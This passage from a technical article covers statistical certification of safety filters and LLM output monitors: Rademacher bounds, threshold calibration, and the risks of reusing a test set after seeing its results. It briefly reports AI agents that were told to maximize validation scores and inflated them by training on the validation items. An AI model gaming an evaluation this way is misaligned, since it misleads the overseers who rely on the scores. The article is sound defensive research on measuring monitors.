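Other classes are too large for a table and have no such shortcut. Suppose the team has a library of 1,000 blocking rules and wants to combine up to ten of them into a filter that blocks an output when any of the ten matches. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ such filters. Pellegrina's network problem has the same mathematical form, with nodes in place of rules, and exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single sequence of signs. Greedy search, which adds the best rule one at a time, has no guarantee here because some signs are negative. Pellegrina instead computes each rule's correlation separately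 and adds up the largest ones, at most ten in this case. This sum is conservative because on average it is at least as large as the true complexity, but it can be up to ten times the complexity of the single rules.

Whether the maximum is practical to compute depends on having an efficient search algorithm for the class. *Selective Rademacher Penalization and Reduced Error Pruning of Decision Trees* (Kääriäinen, Malinen and Elomaa, 2004) notes that the computation required appears to limit the method to fairly simple classes, and applies it to the prunings of a given decision tree, which are the smaller trees left after cutting off branches. Reduced error pruning finds the pruning with the fewest errors in linear time, so a team can run it on randomly labelled items to get the exact maximum. Branching programs are like decision trees, except that separate branches can rejoin. For these, *Learning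 Small Trees and Graphs that Generalize* (Kääriäinen, 2004) shows that even an efficient approximation algorithm would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

### Massart's lemma and what the measure captures

The length of a list already limits its complexity. If N candidates each make at most k errors on the m items, then

R ≤ √( 2k · ln N ) / m.

This is Massart's finite-class lemma. The proof uses the fact that, for any s > 0, the exponential of s times the largest correlation is at most the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all N candidates. A candidate with k errors contributes at most exp(s²k/(2m²)) to this sum on average. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives R ≤ (ln N)/s + sk/(2m²), and choosing s to minimize this bound gives the lemma.

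If the candidates make many errors, the team can do better by subtracting one half from every loss. This leaves the complexity unchanged, because the signs average to 0, and it gives

R ≤ √( ln N / (2m) )

whatever the error rates. For 100 candidates and 3,000 items, the limit is 0.028. If no candidate errs on more than 1% of the items, the original form gives 0.0055, a fifth as much. de Lima, da Silva and Vignatti (2019), in *Shortest Path Centrality and the APSP problem via VC-dimension and Rademacher Averages*, use a refined version in which each candidate enters with its own number of errors rather than the largest number on the list.

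Massart's lemma counts every distinct pattern of errors equally, but the measured complexity also depends on how much the patterns overlap. If a new candidate differs from an existing one on only 10 of 3,000 items, it raises the complexity by at most about 0.0004. Thresholds are an extreme case, since neighbouring thresholds disagree on a single item. With 3,000 distinct scores there are 3,001 possible patterns, and the lemma gives an upper bound of 0.037, while the actual complexity is 0.0144.

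These reductions affect only the term 2R. With 3,000 items and 95% confidence, the sampling term of the Rademacher theorem still adds 7.4 percentage points, no matter how similar or accurate the candidates are.

### Sizing a test suite from a pilot

A sum of m random signs typically has a size of about √m, and the complexity divides such sums by m. For a fixed list it therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√m, and a team can extrapolate from a pilot. Suppose 500 items give a complexity of 0.04. At 95% confidence the predicted slack on m items is

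( 2 × 0.04 × √500 + 4.07 ) / √m = 5.86 / √m,

where 4.07 comes from the sampling term. The slack is 26 percentage points on the pilot itself and falls to 5 points at about 13,750 items. Even with a complexity of 0, it would take 6,640 items to reach 5 points.

The pilot value is uncertain. One step in Pellegrina's analysis bounds the population complexity by R + √(a² + 2aR) + a, where a is ln(1/δ)/m. For this pilot, the bound is 0.069 at 95% confidence, and a team that planned for that value would collect about 20,400 items. If the list has 100 candidates, though, this bound is no better than the one from Massart's lemma, which limits the complexity on 500 items to 0.068 from the number of candidates alone, without any pilot.

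A poor forecast doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the team computes the complexity again on the final sample. The team should draw that sample separately from the pilot. If the team instead adds items to the pilot until the bound is small enough, it is using progressive sampling, which needs a correction.

### Enlarging the sample until the bound is small enough

In progressive sampling, the team starts with a small sample, computes the bound, and collects more items only if the slack is still too large. *Progressive Rademacher Sampling* (Elomaa and Kääriäinen, 2002) uses this method to decide how much data a learning algorithm needs. The algorithm it studies, T2, finds the two-level decision tree with the fewest errors on a sample, which makes the Rademacher penalty computable. The resulting stopping points were much closer than VC-based ones to the stopping points given by heuristics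 about the shape of learning curves. To Kääriäinen's knowledge, this was the first use of data-dependent error bounds to estimate sample size. The paper uses the method to decide when to stop training, but it also applies to choosing from a list.

Each look at the data is another chance for the bound to fail. A team that looks ten times at 95% confidence, and stops as soon as it likes the result, could publish a false bound up to 50% of the time. It must therefore divide the allowed failure probability, δ, among the looks. Pellegrina's algorithm assigns δ/2 to the first look, δ/4 to the second and, in general, δ/2ⁱ to look i. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the team doesn't have to decide in advance how many times to look.

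The correction can require many more items. Suppose the team from the pilot example starts with 500 items and doubles the sample each time. At the sixth look it has 16,000 items, which would be more than enough for a single look. But the slack is still 6.1 points, because this look is allowed a failure probability of only 0.08%. The team reaches 4.5 points at the seventh look, with 32,000 items. Smaller steps waste fewer items per step but require more looks. If the team commits to a maximum of ten looks and allows each a failure probability of 0.5%, the sampling term is 27% larger than for a single look.

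In *Uniform Convergence Bounds for Codec Selection*, Sanford, Cousins and Upfal (2018) combine progressive sampling with pruning to choose the best of several audio compression schemes. They drop a scheme once its confidence interval shows that it is worse than another, so later rounds need a bound only for the schemes that remain. A team choosing among filters could do the same. It would run the weak candidates on fewer items, but it would not save much labelling, since one label per item serves every candidate.

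### Checking a sample before labelling it

Complexity can also be used to test whether a sample is good enough for choosing a filter. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) studies learning algorithms whose guarantees depend on an assumption about the data distribution. In testable learning, a tester first examines the sample. If the tester accepts the sample, the algorithm must return a classifier whose true error rate is within ε of the best in the class, even if the assumption is false. The tester must accept with high probability when the assumption is true.

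Gollakota and colleagues' tester computes the empirical Rademacher complexity and accepts if it is at most ε/4. The algorithm then returns the classifier with the fewest observed errors. Low complexity guarantees that the observed error rates of this classifier and the truly best one are close to their true rates, so the returned classifier can't be much worse than the best. The complexity is computed for classifiers coded as ±1, so the limit of ε/4 corresponds to ε/8 for 0-1 losses. A team could apply the check to unlabelled outputs and collect more of them before paying annotators.

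They also prove that if the population complexity is still at least 5ε on M items, any method of this kind needs on the order of √M items. In the proof, they draw M items, label them by coin toss, and treat this finite collection as the whole population. A tester that draws far fewer than √M items from it will probably draw no repeats, so it can't distinguish the collection from the original distribution and must accept. Because the complexity is high, some classifier in the class fits the coin tosses noticeably better than chance, but the algorithm can't find it because it has drawn almost none of the labeled items.

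The result concerns the gap between the chosen classifier and the best available one. It doesn't certify an error rate, since the best filter on the list may still miss 10% of harmful outputs. Gollakota and colleagues also leave the constant in the sample size unspecified, so the theorem does not directly give the number of test items needed.

### A threshold chosen on 3,000 harmful outputs

Suppose a team has 3,000 harmful outputs with distinct scores and may put the threshold anywhere. The empirical Rademacher complexity, 0.0144, adds 2.9 percentage points to the slack, and the sampling term adds 7.4. If the chosen threshold misses 0.5% of the sample, the team can certify a miss rate of at most 10.8%. Reducing the slack to one percentage point would take about 321,000 harmful outputs.

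The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a much better result for the same problem. It bounds the largest gap between a single quantity's distribution in a sample and its true distribution. The miss rate at a threshold is the share of harmful outputs that score below it, so the inequality covers all thresholds at once. Under the one-sided form, the probability that any threshold's true miss rate exceeds its observed miss rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). The slack is 2.2 points with 3,000 items and one point with 14,979.

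Hoeffding's inequality requires the same 14,979 items for one threshold fixed in advance, so with this method, choosing the threshold on the test set requires no extra items. The Rademacher theorem requires 21 times as many because it must hold for any class, including those without the simple ordering of thresholds.

Most teams also consider false alarms when they choose a threshold, and they need a sample of harmless outputs to measure them. To bound both rates to within one percentage point, with a total failure probability of 5%, a team can apply the inequality to each sample at 97.5% confidence. This takes 18,445 outputs of each kind, harmful and harmless.

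### The best of 100 filters

Separate filters have no natural order, but a union bound can account for choosing among them. The team divides the allowed failure probability by the number of candidates and applies the exact binomial calculation to each. For 100 candidates at 95% confidence, each gets 0.05%. To certify an error rate of at most 1%, the team needs 757 items if the chosen filter makes no errors, the smallest n for which (1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.0005, and 996 items if it makes one error.

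| Candidates | Exact binomial, no errors | Hoeffding, 1 point of slack | Rademacher theorem, 1 point of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 14,979 | 166,000 |
| 100 | 757 | 38,005 | at least 166,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,215 | 61,031 | at least 166,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 84,057 | at least 166,000 |

The union bound treats near-duplicate candidates as if they were unrelated, but this raises the required number of items only slightly, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Making the list of candidates 100 times longer adds 458 items. Even choosing among the 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of blocking rules would require only about 5,700 items if the chosen combination made no errors.

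Sanford and colleagues compare a union bound, which is Hoeffding's inequality corrected for the number of candidates, with a bound based on the maximum discrepancy, whose sampling term has the same factor of 3 as the Rademacher theorem. They find that the union bound always has less slack if the list has at most (2/δ)⁸ candidates, or about 6.5 trillion at 95% confidence, because its whole slack is then smaller than the other bound's sampling term alone. The same argument applies to Rademacher complexity, which is never negative.

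The union bound was tighter in Sanford and colleagues' experiments with MP3 encoders, but they expect it to become the looser bound for larger families of encoders. Their theorem implies that the family would have to be astronomically large for this to happen with their finite-sample bound. They also derive an approximate bound for large samples that uses the variance of the losses, and with that bound the order can reverse for a much smaller family.

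### Local Rademacher complexity

Much of the slack in the Rademacher theorem comes from covering candidates the team would never choose. Filters that err on half the items have the most variable error rates, and they dominate the complexity. Local Rademacher complexity measures only the part of the class with error rates of at most r. As r falls, this part shrinks and so does its complexity, ψ(r). The bound uses the level r* at which ψ(r*) = r*, where the typical random fluctuation is as large as the error rate itself. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Rademacher Processes and Bounding the Risk of Function Learning*, built bounds from such local quantities and showed that in typical problems these bounds shrink at a nearly optimal rate as the sample grows.

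The slack falls much faster with m for good filters. In the threshold example, only the lowest-scoring share r of the harmful outputs matters, which gives ψ(r) = √( 2r / (πm) ) and r* = 0.64/m. The slack for a filter with no errors therefore falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the exact binomial calculation also gives a rate of 1/m.

The constants are the problem. The best-known version, which Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson published in 2005, gives the following bound for 0-1 losses and any K > 1:

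true error rate ≤ K/(K − 1) × observed error rate + 704K · r* + (11 + 26K) · ln(1/δ) / m.

With no observed errors, the team can take K as close to 1 as it likes, and the bound for the threshold is then about 559/m. On 3,000 items this is 19%, worse than the 10.3% from the ordinary theorem, and certifying a miss rate of 1% takes about 56,000 items. A variant replaces the constants 704 and 26 with 6 and 5 but measures the complexity over a larger class. Even if r* were 0, the variant would need about 4,800 items to certify the same 1%. Local complexity explains why good filters need fewer items, but the constants in these bounds are too large to use when choosing a test size.

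### Calibrating a threshold to a target

Current methods for setting thresholds mostly do not use complexity measures. They start from a target, such as a miss rate of 1%, and use labelled data to find a threshold that meets it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these methods on monitors that check a model's output step by step and raise an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold.

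**Upper-confidence-bound calibration** computes an upper bound on the miss rate at each threshold, as if that threshold were the only one, and picks the highest threshold whose bound meets the target. It needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because raising the threshold can only add misses. Suppose the target is 1%, and let t be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 1%. If the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 1%, it must be higher than t, so t had no more misses in the sample and its bound also met the target. The bound at t meets the target with probability at most δ, so the probability of choosing a threshold that misses too much is also at most δ.

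With exact binomial bounds, 299 harmful outputs are enough to certify a 1% miss rate, just as for a fixed filter. On 3,000 harmful outputs, the team can use the highest threshold that has no more than 20 misses. It can also choose any lower threshold, for any reason, since a lower threshold can't miss more. However, the team has to fix the target miss rate in advance. The table compares the methods for a threshold that misses nothing in the sample.

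| Method | Bound on 3,000 harmful outputs | Outputs to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rademacher theorem | 10.3% | 321,000 |
| Local Rademacher complexity | 19% | 56,000 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 2.2% | 14,979 |
| Upper-confidence-bound calibration, exact binomial | 0.1% | 299 |

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It chooses the highest threshold for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target. The true miss rate then meets the target on average over many calibration samples but may exceed it in any particular one, so the method can't provide a certificate with 95% confidence. On 3,000 harmful outputs with a 1% target, it allows 29 misses rather than 20, and the true miss rate is above 1% in about 48% of samples. The smallest usable sample for this target is 99 harmful outputs with no misses, and the true miss rate then exceeds 1% in 37% of samples.

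In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, both methods kept false alarms on harmful-content data within the chosen limits. Conformal risk control generally caught more failures because it is less conservative. How many failures the monitors caught also depended heavily on the score. They caught nearly all unsafe outputs with a verifier fine-tuned for the task on one dataset, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard's scores on red-team conversations. A guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit misses, which need their own calibration on harmful examples.

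Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, applied conformal risk control to screening orders for synthetic DNA. The screener combines sequence similarity, the judgments of five language models and the similarity of text descriptions into one hazard score. Hasan tested it on each of ten taxonomic families of toxins, leaving that family out of training and calibration. About 55 known hazards remained for calibration, so the lowest miss rate the method could target was 1/(n + 1), or 1.77%. A target of 0.1% would require 999 hazards. A guarantee at 95% confidence requires more. If none are missed, 55 hazards certify a miss rate of at most 5.3%, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995.

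The screener missed none of the 5 to 29 hazards in each left-out family. Hasan concludes that the main obstacle to certification is the amount of calibration data, and estimates that the full database would supply about 1,800 hazards per fold. But a new family differs from the calibration data, so the bound includes an extra term for that difference, which Hasan estimates at 19 to 44 percentage points. With a target of 5%, the resulting limits range from 24% to 49%. More hazards from familiar families would lower the 1.77% but would not necessarily reduce the extra term, which is much larger. Hasan's estimate of that term is also a rough approximation rather than an upper bound, so even these limits are not strict certificates.

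Learn-then-test works for candidates in any order. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the target, correcting for the number of tests. The team may then choose any candidate for which that hypothesis is rejected. Using a union bound as the correction gives the earlier figure of 757 items for 100 filters.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) studies an image classifier that should abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Five scores for predicting errors, up to 21 thresholds for each and three sample sizes make 315 rules. Gogulapati fixed them all before looking at the calibration labels and gave each a failure probability of 0.05/315. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, a rule that makes no errors on the images it accepts must accept at least 171, compared with 59 for a single rule fixed in advance. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had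 no threshold that could pass. With 1,000, the best score accepted 85% of the test images, and 2.05% of those it accepted were errors.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order removes the need to correct for testing several of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full failure probability δ and stops at the first one that fails. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily with the threshold, so it covers the error rate among accepted outputs, which can go up or down as the threshold moves. However, one unlucky early failure ends the scan, even if later thresholds would pass.

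Kotte applied the scan to language models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, Kotte certified 51 combinations with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a variance-based bound and 80 with a method based on sequential betting. Most of the rest failed because the models made too many errors. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target among accepted outputs is α, any method must reject at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. For a safety filter, this means that if 5% of outputs are harmful and at most 1% of those that reach users can be harmful, the filter has to block at least 4% of all outputs, however large the test set is.

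### Choosing on one split and certifying on another

The simplest alternative is to divide the labelled items at random before testing. The team chooses a filter on one part and certifies it on the other, where the filter counts as fixed and its complexity is 0. The team can then consider any number of candidates and choose by any method, including training. Kotte proves that the guarantee for combined scores still holds when the combination is fitted on separate data. Gogulapati likewise used separate sets of images for training, fitting the scores, calibrating thresholds and final testing.

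Splitting the test set has little downside in the example with 100 filters. The union bound requires 757 items with no errors. The team could instead use 458 of those items to choose a filter and the other 299 to certify it. A filter with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of making no errors on 299 items, but only a 47% chance on 757. The team can also compare the candidates on the 458 items as often as it likes, if it uses the other 299 only once.

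The disadvantage is that the team has fewer items for choosing a filter. On 458 harmful outputs, filters with true miss rates of 0.1% and 0.5% differ by fewer than two misses on average, so the team may pick the worse one. The certificate would still be valid, but the worse filter is less likely to pass certification. When harmful outputs are scarce and the team only needs to choose a threshold, it can avoid this problem with upper-confidence-bound calibration, which uses every item both to set the threshold and to certify it.

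## Using the same test set again after seeing its results

A team whose filter fails a test will usually patch it and test it again, often on the same items. Reusing the items after seeing the results is called adaptive reuse. The bounds for choosing among candidates do not cover it, because they require the team to list every candidate before seeing any results, and a filter patched in response to a result could not have been on that list.

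Suppose a filter has a true miss rate of 3% and misses 9 of 299 harmful outputs. The team then adds a rule that blocks those nine exact texts, so the patched filter makes no errors on the 299 items. That result would certify a miss rate below 1% if the team had chosen the filter before seeing the items, but the patched filter's true miss rate is still about 3%. On 299 fresh items, it would have about a 0.01% chance of making no errors.

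Keeping the items secret and reporting only scores reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that the usual confidence bounds require the model to be independent of the held-out data, and that feedback from earlier tests makes them dependent.

### How quickly the error can grow

If a team tests k candidate classifiers that it fixed in advance on m items, the largest gap between an observed and a true error rate is on the order of √(ln k / m). Mania, Miller and colleagues point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that the gap can grow like √(k/m) if the team chooses candidates based on earlier test results. For 1,000 candidates and 4,000 items, the first expression is about 0.04 and the second is 0.5.

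A simple strategy based on majority voting reaches the faster rate. Suppose the correct labels of 4,000 test items are decided by coin tosses, so that no classifier can be right more than half the time on new items. An analyst generates 1,000 classifiers that guess at random, submits each one and sees its accuracy. By chance, these accuracies differ from 50% by an average of about 0.63 percentage points. The analyst reverses every classifier that scored below 50%, which makes all 1,000 slightly better than chance on these items. The analyst then combines them by majority vote.

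On any one test item, the expected number of correct votes is 506.3, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(6.3/15.8) = 65.5%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, but the combined classifier is right only 50% of the time on new items. When k is small compared with m, the test set overstates accuracy by about √(k/m)/π.

The table gives the expected overstatement on 4,000 items, in percentage points, for the best of k random classifiers and for their majority vote.

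| Classifiers tested | Best of the list | Majority vote after reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 39.6 |

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives a general form of this result. An analyst who makes on the order of α²m random queries and gets exact answers can then find a query whose answer on the test set is wrong by α.

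Reusing a held-out set can also inflate measured accuracy in an ordinary-looking workflow. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who picks features that seem useful and combines them into one classifier. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 features that had no relation to the labels. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was large enough on both, then built a classifier from up to 500 of them. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

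### RadaBound

*A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (De Stefani and Upfal, 2019) presents RadaBound, the most direct proposal for controlling reuse with empirical Rademacher complexity. RadaBound is designed for analysts who choose each query based on earlier answers. A query is a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a filter's 0-1 loss, and the answer is its average on the held-out set. The user sets a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. RadaBound answers queries until it can no longer guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every answer so far is within ε of its true average.

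It keeps a running version of the Monte Carlo estimate for a fixed list, using the same ℓ sequences of random signs throughout. For each sequence, it stores the highest correlation that any query has reached so far. A new query can only raise these values, and their average is the current complexity estimate R̃. Updating the estimate takes about as much work as evaluating the new query ℓ times.

RadaBound then computes a failure probability for the whole set of queries asked so far. One version, based on Bernstein's inequality for martingales, is

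δ′ = exp( −(ε − 2R̃)² / ( (ℓ + 4√ℓ + 20)/(2mℓ) + 4ε/(3m) ) ),

provided that 2R̃ is less than ε. If δ′ is at most δ(1 − δ), the analyst receives the exact average on the held-out set. Otherwise the procedure halts. De Stefani and Upfal also give a less conservative version based on a central limit theorem, which is only approximate for finite samples.

RadaBound's claimed guarantee is that if it has not halted, all its answers are within ε of the truth with probability above 1 − δ. Under this claim, the analyst may use any strategy and need not decide in advance how many queries to ask. If the claim were correct, a team could use empirical Rademacher complexity to judge when a test set can no longer be reused reliably.

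De Stefani and Upfal tested RadaBound on synthetic data with 4,000 training items, 4,000 held-out items, 500 features and 32 sign sequences. Their learning algorithm ranked the features by their correlation with the label on the training set. It then tried giving each feature, in order, a weight of +1 or −1 and kept the change if accuracy on the held-out set improved. In some runs the labels were random, and in others 50 features carried information about the label. In all the runs they report, RadaBound halted before the held-out accuracy differed by more than ε from the accuracy on fresh data. In several cases it halted only shortly before that point, so it allowed almost as much reuse of the held-out set as was safe.

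### Why the guarantee fails

The majority vote is a counterexample to the guarantee. The analyst queries the test set 1,001 times, once for each of the 1,000 random classifiers and once for the final vote. The Rademacher complexity of these classifiers' losses on 4,000 items is about 0.026, based on the expected maximum of 1,000 normal variables. It rises to about 0.032 if the negative of each loss function is also included, as De Stefani and Upfal's two-sided bound assumes.

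With a tolerance of 0.12 and 32 sign sequences, the higher figure gives a δ′ of less than 0.01%. RadaBound allows a δ′ of up to 9% at 90% confidence, so it would answer all 1,001 queries. Its last answer would be an accuracy of about 65.5%, which is wrong by 15.5 percentage points and so exceeds the tolerance of 12 points. This would happen in nearly every run, because the vote's accuracy on the test set varies by only about a percentage point. RadaBound would also answer every query at a tolerance of 0.10.

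The proof is wrong about what the analyst learns from each answer. De Stefani and Upfal are right that knowing all earlier answers were accurate to within ε changes the distribution of the sample very little, since accurate answers were very likely in the first place. But the analyst chooses the next query using the answers themselves, which contain much more information than the fact that they were accurate. They also assume that overfitting would first show up as one noticeably wrong answer. In the majority vote, the first 1,000 answers are each wrong by less than three percentage points, and the last query adds up these small errors.

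The Rademacher theorem remains valid, but it requires the functions to be chosen independently of the sample. De Stefani and Upfal state this condition correctly, then apply the theorem to the queries that the analyst actually asked, including the vote, which the analyst built from the sample.

A valid bound has to cover every query the analyst might have asked if the sample had turned out differently. In the example, each of the 1,000 classifiers could have been reversed or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes. The complexity of this larger class is at least 0.155. The random signs in the definition of complexity are coin tosses, like the labels, so choosing the reversals to fit the signs instead of the labels gives a vote that matches the signs on about 65.5% of the items. Twice this complexity is at least 0.31, well above the tolerance, so RadaBound would have halted if it had used this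 class.

Dwork and colleagues noted in 2015 that if the sample is large enough for every function in a class of limited complexity, it makes no difference whether the analyst chooses from the class adaptively. But most teams don't know the class of possible queries, because they can't list every patch that engineers might have written in response to every possible test result.

No one seems to have pointed out the flaw in print. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (2020) describes the adaptive result without disputing it, and *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) lists the method among existing techniques.

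De Stefani and Upfal's experiments are still informative about ordinary tuning, because their algorithm made one small change at a time and kept whatever scored better, as many engineers do. With this kind of tuning, the complexity of the classifiers tried so far gave a timely warning. A team could use RadaBound as a signal to collect new items, but not as the basis for a certificate.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

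Developers have reused some public benchmarks for years with much less damage than √(k/m) would suggest. Researchers who built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet found accuracy drops of 3–15% and 11–14%, respectively. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to a shift in the data rather than to adaptive overfitting. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little severe overfitting.

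Mania and colleagues offered one explanation in 2019. They compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on an image. If the models had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened for 62% of images on average, but the actual figure was 85%. Similar models tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same test set, so testing another one adds little risk. (Overlap between loss patterns lowers empirical Rademacher complexity for the same reason.)

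Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models could be evaluated accurately on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With a plain union bound, 257,397 models fixed in advance can all have observed accuracies within one percentage point of their true accuracies, with 95% confidence. Accounting for the similarity between models roughly quadruples that number. This calculation doesn't cover models chosen based on earlier scores. For those, they count every model that an analyst might test in k rounds, which is up to (m + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ because each exact score on m test items can take m + 1 values.

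*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, that developed models for eight tasks using up to several hundred rounds of feedback from one validation set. In all eight tasks, performance on the validation set stayed close to performance on a separate holdout set.

Their explanation is that successful strategies are simple. They had one agent summarize a strategy in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a new agent that had access to the training data but not the validation set. The new agent came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A summary that short can't contain much information about individual validation items, so most of the improvement must have come from strategies that work in general.

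The result changed when Bertran and colleagues let the agents read the validation items and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added label noise. Validation performance was then more than 10% better than holdout performance at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents often produced this gap by training on the validation items.

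*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) found that reuse also becomes risky when a benchmark publishes several scores for each model. One common explanation for why benchmarks survive reuse is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the best result so far, which are rare. With several criteria, many more submissions can be the best on at least one. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed to track the best scores grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But it also grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and a number of criteria proportional to ln k is enough to bring back the √k rate of general adaptive queries.

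Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this with a version of the majority vote on four benchmarks for language models. Each submission was a random rule for sending prompts to one of two models, and the final submission combined the more successful rules by vote. They compared two kinds of feedback. The first revealed a submission's total score only if it set a new record. The second revealed its score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. With task scores, the final submission ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% for record totals. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

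### Whether this carries over to small safety sets

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from large test sets and from comparisons between models, but a safety certificate is usually based on far fewer items and concerns an absolute error rate.

A test set of 50,000 images can guarantee estimates of error rates to within one percentage point for 257,397 models, but 299 harmful outputs are too few to guarantee this for a single filter. If the filter's true miss rate is 1%, its observed miss rate is off by more than one point in about 8% of samples, even without any reuse. Several of the common public sets contain fewer than 299 harmful outputs.

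Safety teams also often need to read the outputs that a filter missed to find out what to fix. This is closer to the condition in which Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted than to the one in which they did not. A team that reports a false-alarm rate and separate miss rates for violence, fraud and self-harm also gives its engineers the richer feedback that Allouah and Duchi warn about.

Similarity between models offers little protection against targeted patches. The filter with nine word-for-word rules agrees with its predecessor on practically every output in deployment but differs from it on exactly the nine test items that decide whether it passes.

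On the other hand, successive versions of a filter usually differ in a few broad ways, such as a new threshold or more training data, and Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that such changes carry over to new data. The size of the effect of reusing a safety test set is unknown. Even for benchmarks in general, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every compared model on the test set. A team that wants a certificate should therefore assume the worst case or restrict what its developers can learn from the test.

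### Noisy answers

One way to restrict what analysts learn is to add noise to the answers they get. Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For each query, it compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns only the training average. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any single record. It prevents the analyst from accumulating many tiny errors the way the majority vote does.

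Thresholdout's guarantee holds for any analyst, but it requires a very large test set. De Stefani and Upfal calculated that Thresholdout needs about 3.7 million held-out items to answer 10 queries to within 0.05 at 90% confidence, with a budget of one. (They print the tolerance as 0.5, but their arithmetic uses 0.05.) They contrast this with the 4,000 items in their own experiments and claim an improvement of almost three orders of magnitude. The comparison is unfair because Thresholdout's guarantee still holds under the majority vote. In the experiment with 10,000 features, Thresholdout prevented overfitting with only 10,000 held-out items, although Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires.

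For only ten queries, the team would do much better to buy new items each time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 new items per query give the same accuracy and confidence, for a total of 10,600 items.

Adding noise is worthwhile only when the number of queries, k, is large. According to *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018), noise reduces the required sample from the order of k to the order of √k, and such methods can do essentially no better. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) shows that a team can skip the noise if it answers each query from a random subsample and outputs only a few bits.

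Huh proves that on the order of ln k items are enough, with an efficient algorithm, if the data distribution is not too concentrated compared with one the team can already sample from. A filter developer may meet this condition, since the model can produce as many unlabeled outputs as needed and only the labels are unknown. However, the required sample grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a factor of 100 million for an accuracy of one percentage point.

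### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed in 2015 for machine learning competitions, releases a new score only when a submission beats the best previous one by a clear margin. The analyst in the majority-vote example would learn almost nothing from it, because few of the random classifiers would improve on the best score by that margin.

Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version that reports only whether each submission improved on the best so far. On all eight tasks, their agents did as well with this one bit of feedback as with full scores.

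The bound for this version comes from counting the possible histories of improvements. If an agent may submit 50 models and the process stops after seven improvements, the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million histories leading to the seventh. Each history determines one model, apart from randomness independent of the validation set, so a union bound over 14 million models holds whatever the agent does. With 5,000 validation items and 95% confidence, the observed error rate is within 2.4 percentage points of the true rate at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh.

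### Pass or fail

Certification requires even less feedback. Suppose an independent evaluator holds the test items, reports only "pass" (no misses) or "fail", and stops at the first pass. If the developers submit a fourth version, they have learned from the test set only that the first three failed, so they would have submitted the same version with any other test set that failed those three. The sequence of versions can therefore be treated as fixed in advance, and the ordinary union bound applies.

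With up to ten attempts, each gets a failure probability of 0.5%, and 528 harmful outputs are enough to certify a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence. With up to 100 attempts, 757 are enough, the same number as for a list of 100 filters. Dwork and colleagues analyze a more general procedure, SparseValidate, in which the analyst may receive a limited number of positive answers before the test set is retired.

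The same counting argument gives the number of test items required for each kind of feedback. The table assumes up to ten attempts, ending at the first one with no misses, and a certified miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence.

| What developers learn from a failed attempt | Harmful outputs needed |
|---|---|
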